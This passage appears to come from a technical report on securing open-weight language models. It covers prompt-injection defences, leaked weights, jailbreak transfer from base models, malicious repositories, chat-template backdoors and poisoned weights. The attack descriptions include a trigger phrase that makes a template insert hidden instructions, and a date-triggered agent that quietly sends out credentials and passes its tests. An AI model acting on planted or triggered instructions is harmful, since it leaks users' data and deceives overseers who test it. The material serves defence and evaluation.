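GPT-5's measured robustness depends heavily on these choices. Planted instructions succeeded against it in 26.3% of INFUSE runs. In the competition, GPT-5 was among the more robust models, and attacks on even the most vulnerable model succeeded only a third as often as attacks on GPT-5 did in INFUSE.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the software that runs the model. INFUSE used a simple agent program that lets the model run one terminal command at a time. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model, task and attack in each case. Only 102 succeeded again. Some would probably have failed on a second try in the original program, but a drop this large is a good reason not to apply one program's attack success rate to another.

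Turning reasoning on or off can also change the result. Most models in the competition ran with reasoning off. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that turning it on made attacks less successful against Qwen3 but more successful against a Llama-based Nemotron model and Gemini 2.5 Flash. So Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that longer reasoning helps against prompt injection doesn't hold for every model.

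Jia and colleagues also repeated individual cases. With reasoning on, two runs of the same case gave different outcomes up to 35% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, they needed three to eleven runs per case in three of the four test environments to identify the more common outcome with 90% confidence. Most benchmarks run each case once. The average over hundreds of cases may still be sound, but a single run is weak evidence of whether the agent is safe in that case.

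### What a low rate means over many attempts

A 0.5% success rate sounds reassuring until the attacker can send more emails. If 200 attempts are independent, the formula from the section on misuse through prompts gives

$$1-(1-0.005)^{200} \approx 0.63$$

or a 63% chance of at least one success.

At that rate, 200 attempts produce one success on average, whether or not they are independent. But as with repeated jailbreak attempts, if the successes cluster in a few weak situations, the 63% chance of at least one success is an overestimate for most targets. The competition results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest clustering, since nobody broke it in 24 of the 37 scenarios.

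CAISI's attacks on a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent succeeded 57% of the time on average across five harmful tasks. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would be almost 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

An attacker may gain more from retrying a failed attack when the model reasons. With reasoning off, 91% of the variation in Qwen3-8B's outcomes came from differences between situations, so repeating an attack in the same situation usually gave the same result. With reasoning on, that share fell to 62%, and outcomes depended more on chance in the model's reasoning.

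The 63% figure is best used as a warning that risk grows with repeated attempts. A deployer can get a more relevant estimate by measuring how often injections succeed against its own agent, separately for each harmful action, and working out how many messages an outsider could send before someone noticed.

### What the deployer has to supply

No model resists every planted instruction, so the deployer has to limit what a successful one can do. Protections vary widely in how much they help and how much useful work they prevent.

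| Protection | Attack success | Effect on the user's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated warnings in the prompt | 58.2% to 14.3% | From 42.4 points better to 16.9 worse, depending on the model |
| Markers around untrusted text | 58.2% to 25.7% | 18.3 points worse for one model, 3.6 for another |
| Separate filter model | 58.2% to about 44% | Not reported |
| Permissions written for each task | 46.5% to 5.6% | Harmless tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 62.5% |
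| Permissions based on a written policy | 46.5% to 0.0% | Harmless tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8% |

The first three rows come from INFUSE, which tested defences on tasks where attacks had worked especially well. The last two come from a banking test by Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*. The two groups of results aren't comparable.

Narrow permissions limit what a planted instruction can do even if the model follows it, because software outside the model decides which actions are allowed. The email assistant in the example only needs to read messages, and with read-only access it couldn't mark the deadline email as read.

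Yu and colleagues tested permissions on a banking agent running an open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, on their own equipment. An existing system, Progent, had a model write permissions for each request. Progent failed mainly on requests like "pay the bill, like last month", which didn't name an account, so the permissions couldn't rule out the attacker's account.

The researchers' own system, NOMOS, turned the bank's written policy into fixed rules. One rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself, which is the kind of task people want an agent to do. In eight of 288 attacked cases, the agent still sent money to the wrong recipient, because the policy allowed payments to any account the user had paid before.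 The test included only 16 harmless tasks, so the effect on performance is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 20.8 percentage points to a gain of 2.1.

Permissions are harder to write for an agent that can run any terminal command. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent to INFUSE and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. With Progent, the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and three of the four other models completed 64% to 75% fewer of users' tasks. Limits enforced by the operating system may suit these agents better. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that such limits stopped attacks more than 15 times as often as either of two prompt-based defences, while agents completed a similar amount of useful work. The defence's developers reported this result themselves, so an independent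 test would be valuable.

Marking emails as untrusted still relies on the model to ignore any instructions in them. A system called CaMeL separates untrusted text more firmly by using two models. One plans the work using only the user's request. The other reads the untrusted material but can't change the plan. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it before any tool runs. A planted email therefore couldn't add a step to the plan, but it could still distort the summary, because the second model has to read it.

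*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of useful work under CaMeL as comparatively modest. Yu and colleagues cite a fall in completed tasks from 84% to 77% in its main configuration, but losses of up to 32 points with other models. In INFUSE, a simplified version of CaMeL adapted to terminal commands did not clearly reduce attacks. The approach seems to work best when an agent has a few well-defined tools.

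Prompt warnings are much easier to add and helped considerably in INFUSE. But the attacks in INFUSE were written in advance and not adapted to the warnings, so a deployer can reasonably add warnings but shouldn't rely on them to protect a bank account.

The agent can ask the user to approve before it sends money, deletes files or shares private data. Software should enforce this step. In a simulated airline service with no attacker, Yu and colleagues gave an agent a written policy that included a confirmation requirement. Of the agent's tool calls that changed something, 66.3% broke the policy. Enforcing the rules outside the model cut this to 2.6%, but the test covered several rules, so it doesn't show the effect of confirmation alone.

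Asking for approval too often is also a problem, because people who see constant requests are likely to stop reading them. An early version of the rules that NOMOS extracted would have required confirmation for eight tools that only read information, so a customer would have had to approve a check of a flight's status. The request also needs to show the actual recipient and amount, taken from the command itself, because a hijacked model might describe the action misleadingly. Confirmation wouldn't have helped much with the deadline email, because few designers would ask a user to approve marking a message as read.

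Logging every tool command and its details, along with the material the model had just read, lets investigators find out what happened, but it doesn't stop the first attack. Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are too long and complicated for people to check effectively, so software has to search them for actions that the user's request doesn't explain.

One advantage of open-weight models here is that the deployer can also monitor the full reasoning trace. Jia and colleagues tested models that read the trace and predicted whether the agent would follow a planted instruction. Cheaper monitors fell significantly short of the best possible prediction in all 15 comparisons, while stronger ones did so in only three of 18. Even a perfect monitor couldn't be certain early on, because the decision often formed gradually as the agent reasoned. A monitor should therefore check the trace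 again just before the agent acts.

### What self-hosting removes

A company that runs downloaded weights doesn't get the developer's filters and monitoring, including any that target planted instructions, and would have to add its own to replace them. OpenAI warns that some users of gpt-oss will need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections in OpenAI's own services.

Missing filters don't fully explain the difference in vulnerability between open and closed models. The competition's organizers asked vendors to switch off their filters, and the Claude and GPT models still resisted attacks better than most others. Even with a good filter, an agent built on a weak open-weight model may therefore be more vulnerable than one built on a more resistant closed model.

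Permissions, confirmation and logging are largely the deployer's job, whether the model is open-weight or closed. A deployer that hosts the model itself has more control over them and can train the model further to resist attacks, but nobody else is watching for failures. Before connecting the agent to real accounts, the deployer needs to test the complete system, including its tools and protections, against attacks written for that system. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the agent software. It should also treat text that comes with the model's files as untrusted, since those files can contain hidden instructions.

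## Checking leaked, copied and altered weights

Hidden instructions can get into a model's files at any point between the developer and the person who runs them. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes across several countries, and that any participant could add harmful behaviour. For example, a company might install a compressed copy of a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 from an account it knows nothing about. Someone could have altered that copy, and it could also have flaws from the original R1. Developers who keep some of their weights private also face the risk that those weights will leak.

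### When restricted weights leak

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024, an unfamiliar model called "Miqu" appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was an early Mistral model and that a customer's employee had leaked it. As far as outsiders know, neither leak involved a break-in at the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites the two as one definite and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

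Not every reported leak involves weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that outsiders had gained access to the restricted model, but did not report that they had copied it. Anthropic can cut off unauthorized access, but Meta couldn't delete other people's copies of LLaMA.

The short list of known leaks is weak evidence that theft is rare. According to RAND, most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

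RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from password theft to bribery, and defined five security levels according to which attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access limits |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, every copy tracked |
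| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Protection against insiders begins at SL3, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. The developer's own security also can't protect a copy that a customer holds, as in the Mistral case.

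The levels rest on expert judgement. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 protections would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to specify its requirements in detail. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but acknowledged that no public information confirms this.

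RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. That applies to the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 and MAI-DS-R1, but not to versions that developers never released, such as the harmful version of gpt-oss that OpenAI made for its tests. Based on Vonk's figure for GLM-5.3, a thief who stole a model with only its refusals removed might save about $1,200. Stealing a model with extensive harmful training could save a seven-figure sum and a lot of expert work.

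A variant trained on private data can expose that data, because language models can memorize parts of their training text. Someone with a hospital's fine-tuned weights could search them for patients' details without leaving any record on the hospital's systems. This risk exists even if the base model is already public, so a developer should protect a variant according to what it adds to the public model.

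### Attacks built on a public base model

An attacker may not need a company's private weights if the company built its model on a public one. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied eight chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and an early DeepSeek model. They fine-tuned each one separately on five public datasets of instructions, programming or mathematics. The attacker in their study has the base model's weights and knows the company used them, but can't inspect the fine-tuned model or send it questions.

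The attack works because fine-tuning leaves much of a model's internal processing intact. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned other models from the same base and recorded which jailbreaks worked on them. They used these results to train simple classifiers that predict from the base model's activations whether a jailbreak will carry over to a fine-tuned model. For models built on Llama 2 7B, the classifiers were right about 75% of the time or more in the deeper layers, even when the target was fine-tuned on mathematics and none of the other models were. An automated search could then favour prompts that the classifiers rated likely to carry over.

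Tan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the same prompt worked on both models:

$$\text{transfer success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} B_iF_i$$

$B_i$ is 1 if the base model gives a harmful answer to prompt $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $F_i$ is defined the same way for the fine-tuned model. The main test used 100 harmful requests. Success rates, averaged over the five fine-tuned models for each base, ranged from 62.6% for Llama 2 13B to 89.0% for the DeepSeek model.

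The choice of attack explains part of this result. GCG, an older automated method, also uses a model's weights to search for jailbreaks, and the two attacks can be compared by their averages over all eight bases.

| Attack | Weights used | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Fine-tuned model | 50% |
| GCG | Public base | 22% |
| Tan and colleagues' method | Public base | 76% |

With the older method, an attacker who had only the base model did less than half as well as one who had the private weights. With the new method, an attacker who had only the base model did better than one who used the older method with the private weights. Keeping the base model's name secret would help somewhat, but prompts built on the wrong base model still often succeeded more than 60% of the time.

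The tested models were fairly small and had no reasoning traces, and the same researchers trained both the practice models and the targets. A real company's training might differ more from the attacker's guess, although changing the learning rate and length of training had little effect. A company that repeats this test on its own model should also send the requests without a jailbreak, to check whether the model inherited the weakness or the company's fine-tuning weakened its refusals.

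Further changes to the fine-tuned models gave little protection. The attack succeeded 54% to 76% of the time after another round of training on human preferences, and 57% to 86% of the time after compression. Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data also helped only modestly, and the attack still succeeded 52% to 75% of the time on the four base models Tan and colleagues used to test defences.

Their own defence cut success on those four bases to between 18% and 31%. Before fine-tuning, the company secretly rearranges the base model's weights in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. Part of the method reorders the hidden units, the intermediate numbers inside a layer:

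$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=(W_2P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_1x+Pb_1)+b_2$$

Here $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the layer's weights, $x$ is its input, $\sigma$ is a function applied to each number separately, and $P$ is a permutation. The other part rescales weights in the model's attention layers so that the changes cancel out.

Reordering alone shouldn't help much, because ordinary training gives essentially the same model whatever order the units are in. The protection presumably comes from the rescaling, which changes how much each training step affects different weights. Testing the two parts separately would help check this. The defence also depends on keeping the modified weights secret. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtained them could approximate the secret changes, so a leak could undo this protection too.

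### Malicious code next to the weights

Some altered downloads attack the user's computer and don't need a working model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that appeared under a similar name in May. The attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script installed software that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

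The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated the numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a model is genuine, and so is a convincing model card.

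The script downloaded its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the malware without changing the repository, and a scan of the model's files could have missed it. HiddenLayer also found nearly identical scripts in six other repositories, including one named after DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another advertised as an uncensored version of Gemma.

Loading a weight file can run code if the file uses Python's pickle format, which can contain commands as well as data. The safetensors format stores the weights and a description of them, so loading a safetensors file doesn't run code from it. But safetensors wouldn't have protected anyone who followed the fake model card's instruction to run a separate script.

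The hub that distributes the files is also a target. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure in July, using a malicious dataset that ran code when Hugging Face's software processed it. The intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its published software packages were clean. Still, an intruder who could replace a model file on a hub might also be able to replace the information users rely on to check it.

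### Altered chat templates

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single text a model reads, with markers that show who wrote each part. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. An attacker can change the template without changing the weights, then upload the file again.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to existing templates. If the user's message contained a chosen phrase, the altered template inserted a hidden instruction ahead of the company's own. Otherwise, it produced exactly the same text as the original. A model that has learned to prioritize system instructions above all others will tend to obey the hidden one.

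The researchers tested 18 models on 500 factual questions each, with and without the trigger phrase and with clean and altered templates. The hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template and the phrase were used together, but changed by less than two percentage points when only one was used. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model correctly answered a priest with the clean template, but gave a plausible wrong answer, a medical doctor, with the altered one.

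The consequences are more serious for agents. Fogel and colleagues ran a shopping agent on an altered copy of Qwen3-14B, using the wording of a checkout form as the trigger. In all four trials, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a public set of office, banking and travel tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded 61% of the time with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%.

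When attacks on Qwen3-8B failed, the model had usually either focused on the user's task or run out of tokens before it finished reasoning, so its lower rate of successful attacks doesn't show that it recognized them. In every successful attack, the model openly discussed the hidden instruction in its trace and prioritized it. A company that monitors the full trace might therefore notice an altered template that its users can't see.

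Defences against prompt injection did little, because they inspect emails, web pages and other outside material, whereas this instruction is already in the model's input. In another test, adding a warning to the prompt reduced the success rate of attacks on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. The altered files also passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans.

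Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 different chat templates, few enough for a hub to review and compare with the originals. Until hubs do so, anyone installing a model can replace its template with the developer's, which removes this kind of attack if the weights are clean.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because nobody can read it as text. An attacker can plant one by fine-tuning a published model or by getting harmful examples into a developer's training text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model required roughly the same number as the smallest, even though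 it trained on more than 20 times as much text.

That backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The result means that a poisoner may not need to control a large share of the training data, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a more complicated behaviour, or that the number would stay the same for a model as large as DeepSeek-R1. If a poisoner succeeded, the honest developer's genuine file would contain the backdoor.

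Someone who fine-tunes the weights can plant a more targeted backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained on pairs of conversations that differed in only two details. In the poisoned version, the system message gave a date in 2026, and the agent made an extra tool call that sent out login credentials. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), which summarizes the results, reports that the agent made the extra call in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in its visible response. Standard safety benchmarks did not detect the backdoor. If a company had tested the agent with a 2025 date and then installed it, the agent would have behaved correctly during testing and started sending out the company's credentials when the date changed to 2026.

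Safety post-training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), although training designed to remove them has worked better in the models researchers tested. If the base model of a derivative such as MAI-DS-R1 had contained a backdoor, a lower score for harmful answers would not have been evidence that retraining had removed the backdoor.

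Detection of poisoned models has improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner looks for memorized poisoning examples and reconstructs possible triggers. The 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 74% to 95%. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 23%.

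The false-alarm rate matters because most models are presumably clean. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 models on a hub have a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. A hub could use the scanner to choose models for closer inspection, but it couldn't reasonably delete every model it flagged.

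The test also covered only backdoors that always produce the same output. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, particularly if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that nearly match the trigger. It offers no guarantee for a large model and doesn't examine the software around the model.

Other methods examine a model's activations while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that did this and could tell when deliberately backdoored test models were about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, so they almost always gave a triggered case a higher score than a normal one. Some worked without any information about the trigger. But these classifiers detect a backdoor only once its trigger appears, so they suit monitoring better than inspection before installation.

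*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method meant to produce clues about a backdoor's trigger. One test model printed an insult whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top suggestions were phrases about deploying the model, but none set off the backdoor. An investigator reading them would have known where to look, but an automatic test that only checked whether they produced the insult would have passed the model.

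When a trusted copy of the base model exists, an investigator can also study how fine-tuning changed it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) both take this approach. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both models would contain it. Both papers cite theoretical work on undetectable backdoors, so a clean result from any of these methods makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out.

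### Flaws already present in the original

A genuine, unaltered model can still behave like one with a backdoor. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike ran the original weights without DeepSeek's filters, so the cause must be in the model.

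CrowdStrike gave each model 50 programming tasks with 121 combinations of irrelevant background details, such as the type of customer and where it was based. It ran each task with each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without these details, but in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

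The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Each combination had only 250 responses, so the increase of 8.2 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 16 points if the responses were independent. CrowdStrike also appears to have highlighted the largest increase among many combinations, and the largest of many results tends to be partly luck. The finding is more convincing because several related terms had the same effect. A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human on 91% of the 85 responses checked.

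In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked, but anyone could open its administration page without logging in. Repeated attempts always produced severe flaws, while a similar site for football fans had much milder ones. When a request involved Falun Gong, R1 refused to write code 45% of the time, sometimes after working out a detailed plan in its reasoning trace.

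CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train the model to write insecure code. Training R1 to follow the party line may instead have taught it negative associations with certain names, which then affected unrelated work. A smaller model distilled from R1 had the same problem, often more severely, so training on R1's answers can probably pass on the flaw.

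MAI-DS-R1 is worth checking for the coding flaw CrowdStrike found in R1, because Microsoft retrained it partly on answers written by R1. Microsoft's large set of examples on blocked political topics may have weakened the association between those topics and insecure code, but answering a question about Tibet is a different task from writing secure code for a Tibetan customer. CrowdStrike doesn't report results for MAI-DS-R1 or any other version of R1 retrained for safety, so its study doesn't show whether such training removes the flaw. Microsoft's scores for harmful answers don't show this either, because its tests didn't measure the security of code written for ordinary requests.

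A company can test this by giving the model the same programming tasks with and without the sensitive terms. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 19% to 27.2%, it would need about 410 independent responses with the terms and 410 without. Using many different tasks is better than repeating a few, because answers to the same task tend to have the same flaws. The company should also try terms from its own business, since CrowdStrike's list covers only some of the words that could affect a model.

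### A checking routine

No single check covers all these problems. The quick checks come first, since there is little point in testing the behaviour of a file that fails them.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Impersonators and unknown redistributors | A hijacked account, or flaws in the genuine model |
| Hash or signature | Changes made after the publisher created it | Anything wrong before then |
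| Safe file format | Weight files that could run code when loaded | Harmful scripts, templates or backdoors |
| Template review | Added conditions and hidden instructions | Backdoors in the weights |
| Comparison with the original | Lost refusals, general changes, triggers included in the tests | Untested triggers, flaws that both models share |
| Retest after compression | Behaviour that compression changed or exposed | Triggers missing from the retest |

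Users should follow the link to the model from the developer's own website, because a search on the model hub may lead to an imitation. They should record the exact version, the account that published it and every step between the original and the copy. If nobody can say who compressed or merged the model, they should choose another copy.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different code. The expected hash should come from somewhere other than the page that hosts the download, or an attacker may be able to change both the file and the hash. A digital signature is better because it also ties the file to the holder of a secret key. These checks should cover every file, including the template and settings. Fogel and colleagues point out that the open-weight ecosystem has no guarantee of template integrity like the one that established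 standards provide for ordinary software.

Developers usually publish full-size weights, while volunteers make many of the compressed copies that people run. These copies can't match the developer's hash, even if nobody has tampered with them. The safest solution is to download and verify the original, then compress it in-house.

Anyone checking a model should use safetensors files where possible and refuse pickle files from unknown sources. GGUF files also avoid pickle, but they can carry an altered chat template. Someone should read any script that comes with the model, and any code the script downloads, before running it. The model should first be loaded on an isolated computer with no stored passwords or network access.

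Reviewers can check a template by comparing it line by line with the developer's version. Reading it without the original is much less reliable, because a legitimate template may contain hundreds of lines and many conditions. Any difference that depends on particular words in the user's message needs an explanation.

Testers can compare a suspect copy with a trusted copy of the original by running both on the same requests, with the same template and settings. If the weights are supposed to be identical, even small, consistent differences deserve attention. If someone has fine-tuned or compressed the suspect copy, differences are normal, and testers have to decide which ones matter. The tests should include harmful requests, harmless requests and the tasks the company plans to give the model.

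Testers can find a trigger by chance only if their tests include it. If a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 real requests, 3,000 randomly chosen requests have about a 95% chance of including it at least once. Testers still have to notice the changed response. A random string that no customer would type could stay hidden through millions of requests. For an agent, testers should also vary the date, including future years, and record every tool call. Monitoring has to continue after installation, because *SilentCall* found that its backdoor was detectable from the agent's tool calls, which can be monitored without knowing the trigger.

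Compressing a model rounds its weights, which can change its answers. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker can also prepare a model that misbehaves only after a user compresses it. The company therefore needs to repeat the harmful requests, harmless requests and tool tests on the exact file it will run. It should store the results with that file's hash, so that anyone who later replaces the file knows the old results no longer apply.

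## Choosing protections and deciding whether to release

Verifying a download protects the person who installs it, but before release the developer also has to consider people who will misuse a genuine copy. The most useful question about any protection is whether it still works once an attacker has the weights.

| Protection | What someone with the weights can do about it |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Remove it, for about $1,200 in the case of GLM-5.3 |
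| Unlearning | Restore the knowledge with brief fine-tuning |
| Tamper-resistant training | Vary the fine-tuning until the resistance fails |
| Filtered pretraining data | Teach the missing material or supply it in the prompt |
| Filter shipped with the model | Leave it off |
| Staged release | Nothing until the weights are out, but then it no longer protects |

Filtering the pretraining data is the protection with the best evidence. Attackers then have to add the missing knowledge to the model, whereas refusal training and unlearning mostly leave it there for them to recover.

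### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers filter pretraining data by removing documents on a dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this for biological threats by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

Their filter had two stages. The first quickly searched every document for terms from a specialist list, but it also flagged many harmless ones. Documents with enough of these terms went to a small language model trained to judge whether the content was really a concern. Casper and colleagues report that the process took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model, because the slower second check ran on only part of the data. The filter still discarded many harmless documents.

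The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the removed subject, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models also substantially resisted malicious fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Defences added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

Ten thousand steps is less than it sounds, because the models were small. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the whole attack needed about

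$$6 \times (6.9\times10^{9}) \times (3\times10^{8}) \approx 1.2\times10^{19}$$

operations, or less than half a day on one modern data-centre chip. Finding 300 million tokens of relevant text would probably trouble an attacker more than paying for the computing.

A more serious weakness of the filtered models was that they could use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. So filtering helps most when the dangerous material is hard to find, and much less when the model is an agent that can search the web or read an attacker's own documents.

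Filtering training data also works better for some subjects than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing material on a whole field of science or engineering can produce durable protection, while removing toxic text or material on a very narrow scientific topic does not. Casper and O'Brien also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so this isn't an independent assessment of that paper. Hacking is a hard subject to filter because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with that needed to write and defend it.

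### Why a filter did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the pretraining data for its gpt-oss models, using a hazardous-material filter it had built for GPT-4o. According to Casper and colleagues, Wallace's team at OpenAI found this filter ineffective.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's filter may have removed less of the surrounding biology, leaving the model with enough background to work out the rest. The gpt-oss models are also much more capable than O'Brien's, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example need more extensive filtering. Suppose a filter catches 95% of a million documents on a dangerous subject. The 50,000 it misses might teach a small model very little but a large one a great deal.

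Web search is another likely reason. In OpenAI's worst-case study, much of the improvement in biology came from letting the model browse the web, and O'Brien's filtered models also failed in roughly that situation. A model may also infer dangerous facts by combining harmless documents, and a filter that judges each document separately would not prevent that.

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how much text each filter removed. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit both this and the computing power used for filtering. The best evidence would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with the filter and one without. That is expensive at the scale of gpt-oss, and a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter failed.

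### Making a finished model resist tampering

A developer that has already trained its model can try to make the weights harder to misuse. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues did this by rehearsing attacks during training. At each stage, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful material, measured how well the copy had learned it, and adjusted the original so that future copies would learn it badly. In simplified form, the training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

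$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_a\left[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\right]$$

$L_{\text{useful}}$ is the model's error on ordinary tasks, and $a(\theta)$ is the set of weights after a simulated attack. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the attacked model's error on harmful material, which the developer wants to be high, and $\lambda$ sets how much this error matters compared with usefulness. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

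The average in that formula covers only the attacks the developer simulated. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested this method and another called RepNoise. They found that small changes to an attack could defeat the defences. In some cases, shuffling the training examples or using a different random seed was enough. An attacker might do either without knowing that the model had a defence.

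Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. RMU, a widely studied method, pushes the model's activations towards random values on text about the dangerous subject, while keeping them close to their original values on ordinary text. Afterwards, the model does badly on questions about the subject.

Hazardous knowledge can remain in a model's weights after unlearning. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous abilities of models treated with RMU, an unlearning method, by fine-tuning them on ten unrelated examples. Those examples couldn't have taught the models about biological weapons, so the information must still have been in the weights. Zora Che and colleagues found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that 16 steps of fine-tuning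 could undo leading unlearning methods.

Developers can test whether unlearning removed a subject by comparing the model with a similar one trained on data that excluded that subject. If the "unlearned" model relearns the subject much faster, the unlearning mostly hid the knowledge. Asking the model questions isn't enough to distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge.

These methods can still make an attack somewhat harder, and combining them with filtered data may be worthwhile. But an attacker needs only one combination of data, learning rate and other settings that works, so a developer can learn little from a claim that a safeguard survives 500 fine-tuning steps unless the testers also varied those settings.

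### Staged release and optional filters

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service and publishes the weights later. While hosting the model, the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or decide not to publish the weights. Staging protects against misuse of the weights only while they remain private. Giving the weights to selected researchers is riskier than hosting the model because the weights can leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did.

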